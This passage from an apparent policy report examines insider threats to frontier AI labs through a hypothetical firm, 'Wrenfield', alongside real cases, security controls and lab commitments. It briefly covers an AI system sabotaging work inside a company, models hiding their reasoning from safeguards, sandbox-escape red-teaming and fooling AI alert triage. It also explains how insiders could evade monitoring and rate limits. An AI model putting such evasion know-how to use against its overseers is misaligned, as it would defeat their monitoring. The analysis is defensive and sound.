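Ding spent almost a year copying files, longer than the several weeks RAND describes for OC2. But he worked alone and uploaded files only periodically, so a higher grade would overstate his resources. The espionage ruling is another reason not to grade him higher, since without those counts no court has found that a state was behind him. Hacktron's three researchers are in OC3 because RAND describes OC2 as a single person. That grade may still understate what they could do, since RAND's figures don't include help from an AI model.

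The three employees are all in the standard tier, where an adversary knows the design but has no keys or weights. That was enough for what they allegedly wanted. A test at this tier starts by giving the adversary the design documents, which is sensible for testing whether an adversary can get past a classifier, but it can't measure how well the documents themselves are protected from theft.

Alfozan's case also shows a weakness in the grid. Planting a recorder required access to the room and knowledge of when and where people met, but no knowledge of how OpenAI's models work. A cleaner with no technical training could have done the same with a shop-bought recorder.

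The grid has no confirmed case in OC4 or OC5, but this is weak evidence that states leave AI companies alone, because a well-run state operation is what a company would be least likely to detect. States have also recruited technology workers before. In 2022, a jury found a former Twitter employee guilty of spying for Saudi Arabia, according to a Wall Street Journal article in Mint. Prosecutors said he had passed on users' private information for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

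The absence of stolen weights from these cases is equally hard to interpret, because the cases fit several explanations. Companies may guard weights better than documents, and a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes is easier to notice than the transfer of a PDF. The people involved may also have had more use for designs and plans than for a model. Or someone may have taken weights without being detected.

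The known cases show that an insider can cause a serious loss without special privileges. Ding had the access his job required, and the 2023 intruder read what any OpenAI employee could read. If Wrenfield protected only its weights and left its design documents on a company-wide Slack channel, it would still be vulnerable to most of the attacks in the table.

### Why the cases cannot give a rate

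It is tempting to divide the number of known cases by the number of employees and call the result the risk of a leak. But the number of known cases depends on more than how often people leak:

known cases = holders × years × yearly leak rate × share that anyone detects × share that becomes public.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20,000 people held important secrets at AI companies for five years, or 100,000 holder-years. The 0.1% yearly rate assumed for Wrenfield would produce about 100 leaks. One proven case, Ding's, would mean that about 1% of leaks had come to light and ended in a conviction. Grimes's yearly rate of four in a million would produce an average of 0.4 leaks, with a 33% chance of at least one. Ding's conviction is therefore compatible with both rates, although the first is 250 times the second.

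More proven cases could rule out the lowest rates. If courts also found that Li and Alfozan had leaked secrets, there would be three proven cases, and the chance of three or more at Grimes's rate would be less than 1%. But that result would depend on the invented number of holders, and even with a reliable number, no count of known cases could rule out a high rate.

Security experts sometimes fill this gap with a guess. Randy Watt, who runs a consulting firm that assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." That would mean companies catch about one insider in seven. The article gives no evidence for the figure, which makes his firm's services more attractive. SC Media cites industry reports that insiders account for 60% of data breaches. Even if that is correct, it is a share of known breaches and doesn't measure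 how many employees cause one.

Discovery delays in known cases are similarly biased. Ding was arrested more than 21 months after his first upload, and the recordings at OpenAI had allegedly gone on for weeks before anyone found a device. An average delay calculated from such cases would be too short because it leaves out leaks that nobody has discovered yet.

Companies also influence which cases become public. McConnell notes that Google itself reported Ding to the authorities, and did the same in a second case, *United States v. Ghandali*. A company that quietly dismissed an employee might leave no public record. Hacktron and Cathedral announced the break-ins they carried out, which a criminal group or an intelligence service would have little reason to do.

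Finally, the known cases are skewed towards methods that leave traces. Ding's uploads left files in an account under his name, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in a meeting room. Talking to a friend leaves no such evidence, so the public record is likely to overstate how common file theft is relative to leaks in conversation.

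## Which controls limit what an insider can do?

Neither Linwei Ding at Google nor the 2023 intruder at OpenAI needed special privileges. To prevent similar losses, a company has to decide what access each job needs and make it hard for anyone to get more. An insider at Wrenfield might want to steal a model secret, misuse the model in place or tamper with its safeguards, and few controls work against all three.

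### Giving each login less power

Least privilege means giving each account only the permissions its owner needs. RAND includes a simple version at SL1, with a few fixed roles such as engineering and human resources. These roles are crude, because an engineer who repairs Wrenfield's billing system would get the same access as one who repairs its classifier. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a finer version, in which the server also checks the person's project, device and location before opening a file.

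Permissions can also expire. Suppose an engineer adjusts the classifier threshold twice a month and needs an hour each time. If her permission is permanent, someone who steals her login can change the threshold during any of the roughly 730 hours in a month. If she has to request permission for each task, and it ends after an hour, the thief has only two hours a month. At any other time, the thief would have to request permission for an invented task, which would leave a record.

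These limits reduce theft, misuse and tampering. For example, the support clerk who could mark any customer as a vetted laboratory would be able to mark only the applicants assigned to him. But the limits can't stop an insider whose job requires a dangerous permission. The engineer could still weaken the classifier during an hour of access she requested for a genuine repair.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to reduce the number of people authorised to access model weights. Some said the weights can't be secure unless that number falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND suggests that the conflict can be eased with restricted software that lets many researchers use a model without being able to copy its files.

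### Requiring a second person

Two-person approval blocks a sensitive action until a second authorised person agrees to it. Wrenfield could require this for exporting the weights, which would hinder theft, and for changing the classifier, which would hinder tampering. It couldn't require approval for every question staff ask the model, so the rule does little about misuse in place.

Suppose 20 people can approve an export of the weights, and each has the 0.1% yearly chance of being corrupt that the earlier leak calculation assumed. If they are independent, the chances for one year are:

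- nobody is corrupt: 0.999^20 ≈ 98.02%
- exactly one person is corrupt: 20 × 0.001 × 0.999^19 ≈ 1.96%
- at least two are corrupt: the remainder, about 0.02%

Without the rule, one corrupt person is enough, and the chance of that is about 2%, so the rule cuts the risk by a factor of about 100. The benefit could be larger, because two corrupt people may not know each other to be corrupt. If Wrenfield's software picks the approver at random, a corrupt requester has only a 1 in 19 chance of getting the one other corrupt holder, and an honest approver might report the request.

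The calculation assumes independence and assumes that nobody can get around the rule alone. The next table shows what happens when either assumption fails. The percentages in its middle column are invented, except for the first.

| Situation | Assumption | Yearly chance of an improper export |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt holders act independently | Each holder has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt | 0.02% |
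| A corrupt holder tries to recruit a colleague | The attempt works 5% of the time | 0.1% |
| Approvers don't read what they approve | A corrupt holder's request gets through 10% of the time | 0.2% |
| One administrator account can approve for anyone | Someone has a 1% chance of stealing and using it | 1% |

Recruiting a second person is easier than it sounds, because that person doesn't have to know that anything is wrong. RAND points out that spies can lie about who they are and what they want, and fit the story to the target's beliefs. A corrupt Wrenfield researcher could tell a colleague that the copy was for an urgent safety test. An executive whom nobody dares to refuse also defeats the rule.

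The administrator account raises the risk more than anything else in the table, to about 50 times the independent figure, even if all 20 approvers are honest. Wrenfield could remove this weakness by ensuring that no account can both change the list of approvers and export the weights.

Another possible control is threshold cryptography, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include among their measures. It splits a secret key into shares and requires a minimum number of them to use the key. In a simple version for two people, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. Together, the two points determine the line and therefore the key, but one holder alone learns nothing about the key because a line through a single point could cross the axis anywhere.

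An administrator who added a false name to the list of approvers would still lack a second point. But in this simple version, a machine has to combine the two points, and whoever controls it could copy the key. More elaborate schemes avoid this by using the points without ever assembling the key.

### Slowing down a copy

At SL4, RAND also recommends hardware that limits how fast data can leave a company's weight storage. An administrator can change a software limit from a keyboard, but a hardware limit is much harder to remove.

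Suppose Wrenfield's model has a trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes, so the weights take up 2 terabytes, or 2 million megabytes. If data can leave at no more than 1 megabyte per second, copying the weights takes

2,000,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000,000 seconds, or about 23 days.

The same copy would take less than half an hour over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits per second. The limit gives Wrenfield 23 days to notice the theft, but if nobody checks the traffic during those days, the thief still gets the whole model.

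A thief could also cut the time to about 6 days by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which would make the copy slightly worse. If Wrenfield had 20 servers, each with a full copy of the weights and its own limit, a thief who controlled them all could take a different twentieth of the weights from each and finish in about 28 hours. The limit therefore has to apply to the total data leaving the building.

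The limit also has to leave room for customers. An answer that appears at 20 words per second uses about 120 bytes per second, so 1 megabyte per second is enough for about 8,000 answers at once. If Wrenfield grew to serve 80,000 at once, it would need a limit ten times as high, and a thief who used all of it could copy the weights in just over two days. But the thief would have to share the connection with customers or disrupt the service, which might give him away.

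This trade-off may help explain why RAND's experts had what it calls a heated debate about such limits. Some thought the limits would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and very harmful to that work.

Rate limits can slow the theft of model weights, but they don't stop an insider from leaking an idea. A 300-word description of a training method takes up about 1,800 bytes. Even if Wrenfield cut its limit to one byte per second, the description would get out in half an hour, while the weights would take more than 60,000 years. The researcher who knows the method could also explain it to someone in a two-minute conversation, without using Wrenfield's network.

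### Running weights that operators can't read

Limits on copying protect stored weights, but the servers that answer customers need the weights in usable form. Confidential computing aims to let a server use them without showing them to the people who run it:

1. Wrenfield encrypts the weights and keeps the decryption key on a separate key server.
2. When a model server starts, its processor takes a fingerprint of the software it is about to run and signs the fingerprint with a secret built into the chip.
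3. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. It releases the key only if they match.
4. The processor decrypts the weights inside a protected area of memory. An administrator who reads that memory from outside sees only encrypted data.

Confidential computing addresses theft by system administrators and by staff at a cloud provider. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that it was an important next step for protecting weights. But an insider who can add to the list of programs approved to access the weights could approve one that prints them. The method also relies on the chip's manufacturer and on nobody finding a physical way to extract the chip's secrets. Staff who are allowed to send questions to the model can still misuse it.

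RAND suggests going further at SL5, with devices modelled on hardware security modules. Banks and other companies keep secret keys in these modules, which can use a key without releasing it. A similar device for AI would accept a question and return an answer, with no command for exporting the weights. RAND says such devices need more research and development.

### Watching for unusual behaviour

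Logs help a company find out what happened and who did it, unless the insider deletes them, as Xuechen Li allegedly did at xAI. At SL2, RAND requires a system that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would put the most important records on storage that physically can't be overwritten.

Anomaly detection compares each person's activity with their usual pattern. If a Wrenfield researcher normally opens 10 documents a day and suddenly opens 400, the software alerts the security team. A patient insider can avoid this by copying slowly. Two extra documents each working day would add up to about 500 in a year, close to the number of files prosecutors first accused Ding of taking.

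Making the software more sensitive would catch more insiders but also flag more honest staff. Suppose it monitors the 200 people who know Wrenfield's safeguards, wrongly flags 1% of them each month, and catches 90% of those who leak. It would raise about 24 false alarms a year and, at the assumed leak rate, catch a leaker about once every five and a half years. Wrenfield would investigate more than 130 innocent people for each guilty one, so it should respond to an alert by asking the person questions rather than accusing them.

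Other software is meant to stop data from leaving, though Ding allegedly got past Google's by copying text into notes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a stronger method, file tainting, in which the operating system marks a sensitive file and everything made from it. If it worked as intended, Ding's notes and PDFs would have carried the mark, and the computer would have blocked their upload. File tainting couldn't mark a photograph of the screen or a page that someone copied by hand.

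A canary trap helps identify a leaker after a leak. Wrenfield gives each team a slightly different version of a training recipe, and if one version turns up at a competitor, Wrenfield knows which team it came from. Two people who compare their copies can find the differences, and someone who explains the method in their own words may leave them out. The trap can also mislead honest researchers if an altered number matters to their work.

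### Hiring, training and departure

Vetting is meant to keep dangerous people out, but it works poorly against a well-prepared spy. RAND warns that an intelligence service can train people long before it chooses a target, because many organisations look for similar qualities in applicants. Such a recruit may have excellent references and no criminal record.

An honest recruit may also become a threat later. Aviv Nahum, who runs a company that sells software for detecting insider risks, told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that the traditional approach is to check who someone is and then trust what they do. This can miss a threat that develops over time. Nahum has a commercial interest in continuous monitoring, but Wrenfield can act on his point without buying software. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest compulsory holidays and job rotation for people with powerful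 access. An employee who must hide something every day will find that harder when a colleague takes over the job for two weeks.

Training is for people who might leak a secret unintentionally. In one scenario OpenAI has presented to staff, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. According to Mint, the company also tells staff to use privacy screens on public transport, avoid wearing its logo outside the office, and wipe whiteboards in case a cleaner is a spy.

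These precautions address elicitation, the intelligence term for drawing out information through ordinary conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that AI researchers are vulnerable to it because they like to discuss technical problems and may not realise which details are secret. Training won't stop someone who has already decided to sell secrets.

Blame-free reporting may help someone whom a spy is trying to blackmail. RAND describes recruiters who persuade a person to do something small, such as copying one file, and then threaten to expose them unless they do more. The victim's best chance is to report the first mistake. RAND wants staff to be able to report a lost device easily and without blame, and Wrenfield could let its staff report a copied file the same way.

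When an employee leaves, the company should close their logins, cancel their building passes, collect their devices and ask them to confirm that they have deleted its data from personal accounts. These steps stop a former employee from using old access, but not from keeping what they took earlier. Ding downloaded files shortly before he resigned, so Wrenfield should also review a departing employee's activity over the previous few months.

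The company can't take back what a departing employee remembers. A confidentiality agreement may discourage them from sharing it, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that former employees may not recognise their knowledge as a trade secret. An exit interview that names the protected subjects would at least keep them from claiming ignorance.

### What insight levels 3, 4 and 5 add

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combine many of these controls into five insight security levels, which protect design knowledge and training methods. Each level includes the ones below it and should stop attackers of the same grade on RAND's scale. The insight levels supplement the security levels for weights, and a company can choose a different level for each. For example, Wrenfield might want SL4 for its weights and only insight level 2 for its methods.

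The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, while the higher levels change how people work. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and staff receive security training.

| Insight level | Some of the measures it adds | Cost to research |
|---|---|---|
| 3, against crime syndicates and insiders | Compartments with codewords, access lists and separate confidentiality agreements; temporary administrator access; monitoring of behaviour; screening of new staff; no personal devices or USB drives | Noticeable limits on daily work, comparable to those at defence contractors |
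| 4, against most state operations | A separate encryption key for each compartment; two-person access to the most sensitive methods; no Wi-Fi in secure buildings; approval of foreign travel; reporting of relationships that could create a conflict or a risk of coercion; review of publications | Slower collaboration and less personal freedom; some measures take a long time to prepare |
| 5, against most top-priority state operations | Staff in the most sensitive compartments work in only one; physically isolated buildings; security clearances; no remote work; separate suppliers; possibly housing on site | Great difficulty in combining ideas from different areas; security takes priority even when systems fail |

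Brass-Gershovich and colleagues show the difference by following their data researcher, who needs a summary of a secret training recipe, through each level. At level 2, her manager asks the recipe team's leader for the summary.

At level 3, someone cleared for the recipe's compartment writes a summary that leaves out the recipe's techniques. The summary passes through a logged channel, and the monitoring system raises an alert because these two compartments have never exchanged anything. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. The system puts a unique mark on the researcher's copy and tracks any document she makes from it.

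At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through an administrator who isn't cleared to see the technical content. Two researchers write the answer, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device at a designated place, with two people present.

The delays add up when each question depends on the last answer. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer takes an hour at level 2 and three working days at level 5. A project with 20 such questions would spend 20 hours waiting at level 2 and 60 working days, about three months, at level 5. The researcher also loses the chance to read the recipe herself and notice something the summary left out.

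In return, an attacker gets less from each success. At level 4, even someone who controlled all the data team's computers couldn't read the recipe, because it has a different encryption key. At level 5, an attacker would need a separate operation against each compartment, so stealing everything takes more work as the number of compartments grows. Even then, a member of the recipe team could remember the recipe and tell someone.

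Experts disagreed about physical measures such as soundproof rooms and shielding against radio signals. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity questioned whether these measures were necessary or worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence considered them essential for defending against states.

The recorder at OpenAI gives some support to the second group, since software that monitors files can't detect a microphone behind a television. But the physical measures have to suit the threat. Level 4 includes sensors that detect unusual radio signals, but these might miss a recorder that stores sound without transmitting it. A ban on outside devices, enforced by searches, would have been more relevant if it had covered conference rooms as well as laboratories.

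### Could the controls silence whistleblowers?

A Wrenfield employee who believes the company is hiding a dangerous fault in its model may behave much like a thief, opening documents outside her usual work, saving copies and contacting someone outside the company. Monitoring software could flag her before she reports anything, and a review of what employees publish could stop her from speaking publicly. Compartmentalisation also makes it less likely that anyone sees enough to recognise wrongdoing.

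This matters most when the company's leaders are the adversary, because controls for investigating leaks would then help them find the employee who could expose them.

People who favour strict controls can reply that whistleblowing and secrecy don't have to conflict. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection at insight level 2, before most of the monitoring begins. An employee can also report a skipped safety test at Wrenfield to a regulator without handing over the weights or a training recipe.

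An official channel can also protect an employee from spies. RAND warns that a recruiter may pose as someone who shares an employee's wish for their company to be more open. An employee who has a regulator's verified contact details is less likely to turn to a foreign agent by mistake when looking for a sympathetic outsider.

The reply is persuasive only if the channel sends reports to someone outside the company's management. The protection at insight level 2 covers reports of "security concerns", which might not include a complaint that the company misled the public about its model. Wrenfield would also need to protect such complaints, name an independent recipient, and forbid its security team to investigate anyone for contacting that recipient. Without those changes, an employee's report might go to the executive it is about.

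### Suspicion by nationality

AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and much of the field's top talent comes from China. According to Mint, several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals at AI and technology companies a security vulnerability and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. At insight level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues limit certain methods to people cleared under one country's system, such as cleared US persons, and rule out routine sharing with foreign-national staff.

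The obvious objection to excluding people by nationality is that it treats them as suspects because of where they come from. It also excludes mostly innocent people. Suppose people of one nationality had a 0.5% chance of leaking in any year, five times the 0.1% assumed for everyone else. There is no evidence for this fivefold difference, but even then 199 out of 200 of them would leak nothing that year.

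A nationality rule also misses many spies. Robert Hanssen, who worked for the FBI, said he spied only for money. Ana Montes spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence because she opposed US policy in Central America. RAND uses both as examples of insiders whom an adversary can pay or persuade, and both would have met a citizenship requirement.

Supporters of such restrictions can answer that they are worried about pressure from a foreign government, not disloyalty. A state can threaten even a loyal employee's parents if they live within its reach. RAND cites reports that China has intimidated and coerced exiles around the world, and accusations that Russia threatened to kill the families of Ukrainian intelligence officers to make the officers spy.

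This is a serious risk, but nationality is a poor measure of it, since an American citizen may have close relatives in China while a Chinese citizen may have none there. A clearance process that considers each person's situation addresses the risk better than a ban on a nationality, although it can still be unfair to people with families abroad. Wrenfield should also offer help to anyone who receives a threat. Employees who think their nationality already makes them suspects have a strong reason not to report threats.

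Reducing the number of people with access doesn't raise this problem, because Wrenfield can decide who keeps access based on what their work requires, without asking where anyone was born.

### The loss of an open research culture

AI researchers are used to sharing results with colleagues, at conferences and in papers. Many of the ideas behind current models, including the attention mechanism, became public this way. If every company had kept such discoveries in compartments, the field, including its work on safety, would probably have moved more slowly.

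Restrictions can harm safety inside a company too. Suppose Wrenfield's safeguards team isn't allowed to know that a new training method makes the model better at hiding its reasoning. The team might keep relying on that reasoning to detect misuse. Keeping the secret would then weaken Wrenfield's own protection, even though an outside thief would have gained nothing from learning it.

Supporters of tighter security can reasonably answer that Wrenfield doesn't have to protect everything at the same level, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that a company could publish some insights to advance science. Supporters can also reasonably answer that openness inside a company differs from openness to the world. If a competitor or a foreign state steals a method, the public doesn't learn it, so the theft brings few of the benefits of publication.

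The hardest cases are methods that many people need for their work but that would be dangerous if leaked. For these, Wrenfield could give a few safety researchers access to several compartments and monitor that access more closely. Insight level 5 would forbid this for the most sensitive compartments, because a spy who recruited one of those researchers would gain access to several compartments at once. Under that rule, Wrenfield would have to put safety staff inside each compartment, and none of them could examine the whole system.

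## What do frontier laboratories commit to, and who checks?

People outside an AI company can't see how many of its staff can reach the weights, or whether the second person in a two-person rule reads what they approve, so they mostly have to rely on what the company publishes. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first company to release a policy for managing catastrophic risks from its own models. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar policies, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

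In these documents, Anthropic has named types of insiders it doesn't promise to stop, while OpenAI lists its controls without saying which types of insiders they should stop.

### Which insiders did Anthropic promise to stop?

Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it required models with certain dangerous capabilities to meet its ASL-3 Security Standard, which covered theft of the model weights. Anthropic aimed to be "highly protected" against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard did not cover state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, or about ten other groups with state-level resources.

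In the March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a footnote to the promise about employees excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, Anthropic broadened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because Anthropic defined it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has standing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. At Wrenfield, the salesperson with a grudge would be a basic insider, while the researcher who runs the model every day would be a sophisticated one, even if she is a poor hacker. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders but not against sophisticated ones.

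RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders who already have significant access. In May 2025, Anthropic amended its similarly named ASL-3 standard so that it no longer covered these insiders. Anthropic called the amendment a minor revision in its public log, although the change excluded the employees best placed to steal a model.

Anthropic still had controls that could hinder those employees. Its non-binding plans from October 2024 included requiring several people to approve access to the weights, planting fake weights to lure thieves, and regularly sweeping its offices for listening devices. The exclusion means Anthropic didn't promise that such measures would be enough to stop those employees.

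### Was the exclusion justified?

Anthropic explains the change in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). One danger ASL-3 addressed was that large numbers of people would get a model that had no safeguards and could help them make weapons. Anthropic thought a universal jailbreak, a single trick that defeats a model's safeguards on many requests, was more likely to cause this than theft, and added that relatively few employees could steal the model. The other danger was an AI system sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require stealing weights.

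The comparison with jailbreaks leaves out what a thief might do with the weights. A thief who posted them online would give everyone a model without safeguards, and Anthropic couldn't patch those copies the way it can patch a jailbreak on its own servers. Theft could therefore be less likely than a jailbreak and still contribute much of the total risk.

The argument also depends on how many people can reach the weights. At the leak rate assumed for Wrenfield, the yearly chance of a leak would be about 5% with 50 independent holders and 86% with 2,000. It therefore matters whether the excluded group includes staff and executives at the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models.

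Critics of the broad reading, which counts cloud executives as insiders, have three pieces of evidence from the 2025 text:

- The footnote about insiders is attached to the words "internal employees".
- Corporate espionage teams are on the list of attackers that Anthropic aimed to stop, with no exception for its suppliers.
- A separate clause required Anthropic to document how its models would meet the standard in a partner's environment.

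Defenders of the broad reading can answer that the definition depends on access to systems that process weights and doesn't mention who employs the insider. Anyone with authorised access is hard to stop, whoever employs them. Defenders also argue that the main danger from models of that generation was individuals or small groups of terrorists, who are unlikely to have a cloud executive's help.

The critics' reading fits the text better. The point about terrorists is a reason to exclude cloud executives from the promise, but it doesn't show that the policy excluded them.

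### What does the 2026 policy promise?

Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026 and has amended it several times since. The July 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the industry. The recommendations are much stricter about insiders.

The strictest recommendation applies once AI can automate AI research. Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. At that point, a company should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with the highest level of access couldn't add much to the risk of a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive, and security roughly in line with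 RAND's SL4.

The table applies three versions of Anthropic's wording to people at Wrenfield. The entries are interpretations, because Anthropic doesn't discuss these cases.

| Person | March 2025 standard | May 2025 standard | 2026 recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesperson with no route to the weights | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Researcher with access, acting alone | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
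| Researcher recruited by a foreign state | Excluded if "highly sophisticated" | Excluded | Covered |
| Chief operating officer who can request a copy | Probably covered | Probably excluded | Covered |

Besides theft, the recommendation covers harms that the ASL-3 Security Standard left out. Under it, companies would also account for misuse of internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the public product, and for unauthorised changes to a model.

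Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold is less demanding. It intends to keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. It also plans to research unusual ways of protecting weights from the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic doesn't promise that these measures would stop an insider, though they could help catch one.

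In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the policy's references to insiders, the chief executive and SL4. But he overstated the commitment when he wrote that security must now protect against insider threats, because Anthropic says it can't promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

Anthropic gives competition as its reason. It argues that if a careful company paused to improve its protections while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, described similar pressure in a post reported by The Indian Express, writing that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

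GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain commitments it won't follow. It also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Competition is a stronger reason against pausing development than against controlling insiders. Wrenfield could keep training its models while requiring two people to approve every export of its weights. The full set of SL4 measures would slow its research, but a company could adopt many of the controls without falling far behind.

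Some of Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If it has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay development if it can't yet do so. Both commitments rely heavily on Anthropic's own judgement of what other companies are doing.

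### Who inside Anthropic can see the full picture?

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, with sensitive details removed. Until July 2026, it had to share the complete version with all staff who had regular clearance. Now it has to share the complete version with at least 200 employees and a minimally redacted version with everyone else who has regular clearance. Anthropic said that some of the information was sensitive enough to need tighter compartments as the company grew.

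The change reduces the number of people who could leak the report, but also the number who could notice if the public version hides something important. Anthropic gives this kind of checking as one purpose of sharing the report internally. Two hundred readers are still enough to make a cover-up difficult, unless management chooses only people who are unlikely to object.

Anthropic removes details from the public version of its list of safety goals, the *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. Every full-time employee gets the complete version, so a foreign intelligence service could read it by recruiting just one of them. Anthropic should therefore test its protections against an adversary who has the complete roadmap, as in the standard tier of the biometric models.

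### What does OpenAI promise?

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, has a short entry on insider threats. OpenAI screens employees and contractors, trains them regularly and monitors for unusual activity. It also runs models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. Listing sandboxes under insider threats suggests that OpenAI also sees its models as possible insiders, although it doesn't say so.

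Other entries cover access to unreleased weights, which presumably include those of models that OpenAI sells only as a hosted service. OpenAI encrypts these weights, requires approval from several people, and keeps detailed logs. It also limits how fast authorised staff can use tools that connect to the weights. Some of the wording is weaker, such as the statement that the granting of such access "may be monitored and logged", which would allow OpenAI to grant access without a record.

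OpenAI's framework doesn't exclude any insiders, but this doesn't make it stronger than Anthropic's 2025 standard. OpenAI describes its controls without claiming they would stop a researcher, a recruited spy or an executive, and it names no RAND security level. If a researcher stole the weights despite every listed control, OpenAI could still say it had done what the framework described.

The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* made a similar complaint about an earlier document, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's main policy on severe risks. It asked OpenAI to say which attackers it planned to withstand and which it didn't, and cited Anthropic's policy as an example to follow. Readers can criticize Anthropic's footnote partly because it was specific enough to show which attackers it omitted.

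OpenAI reports outside checks on its security: SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of months, and certification to ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. These checks could reveal that OpenAI wasn't reviewing permissions as it claimed, but they aren't designed to show whether a determined researcher with valid permission could copy a model.

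Two accounts of OpenAI show how hard it is to judge a company by reports of its controls. In July 2025, City AM's *OpenAI's security crackdown signals new AI battle* described fingerprint scans, offline work areas and "information tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could discuss it. A Reuters report in The Indian Express later cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices who described broad internal access to its code. Both accounts may be accurate, because a company can isolate a few projects and leave most of its code open to staff.

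### What changed in 2026?

In August 2026, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' anonymous sources. Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product development executive who recently took charge of securing the company's internal systems, made the change. If the figure is right, this was a large commitment of staff, but the figure doesn't show how much of the work concerned insiders.

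OpenAI now uses AI models to search its systems for ways an attacker could get in, including permissions that give people more access than they need, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). AI also does the first sorting of almost all security alerts, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions. This could help with the many false alarms that monitoring produces, but it also gives AI systems a role in deciding which suspicious behaviour a person sees. OpenAI would therefore need to test whether an insider could write messages or name files in a way that makes the system ignore them.

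Most of the other changes OpenAI announced apply to its models, not its staff. It developed a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity by a model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with access to tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and that it has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated systems.

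These measures could also make some human attacks harder, since an engineer who used an AI agent to look for secret files would be more likely to trigger an alert. Photographing a screen or recording a meeting would still avoid all of the measures.

On 2 November, OpenAI announced it was preparing another internal "security sprint" with outside researchers from Cathedral, the start-up that had said a few days earlier that it had hacked into Anthropic. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to attack OpenAI's defences. OpenAI is also raising the rewards it pays to people who report security flaws, according to *'Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient'* (Hale, 2026).

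The sprint would provide the best evidence about insiders if some of Cathedral's researchers started with an ordinary employee's login, because a team that starts from outside mainly tests how hard it is to become an insider. A successful defence would be more convincing if OpenAI published what the team had tried and a group that wasn't OpenAI's partner confirmed the result.

Anthropic has also reported progress, mostly against misuse by outsiders. It set itself a goal of "world-class" internal red-teaming, in which staff try to defeat the company's own safeguards, by January 2027. Anthropic's *Previous goals* lists this goal as completed on 6 October 2026, based on the company's own judgment.

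Some of the year's problems needed much simpler fixes. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists three lapses at Anthropic in spring 2026: an unauthorised group used Mythos Preview through contractor access, a misconfigured website system revealed information about that model early, and Anthropic accidentally published source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. The article calls on AI companies to make joint security commitments in their safety policies, which would partly answer Anthropic's worry about acting alone.

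### What does the law require?

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised transfer or modification by people inside or outside the company. OpenAI meets this requirement with its *Frontier Governance Framework*. Anthropic keeps its compliance documents separate from its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

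SB 53 therefore covers insider threats, but it doesn't set a security level. Wrenfield could comply by describing modest controls and applying them as described. A company that promised SL4 and reached only SL3 could face more legal trouble than one that promised very little, which gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks.

California's law, as enacted in 2025, also does little to reveal thefts. It counts stolen weights as a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report to the state, only if the theft results in death or injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed in June that any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights should count. If a Wrenfield researcher quietly sold the weights to a competitor, the theft would count under Anthropic's definition but probably not under California's.

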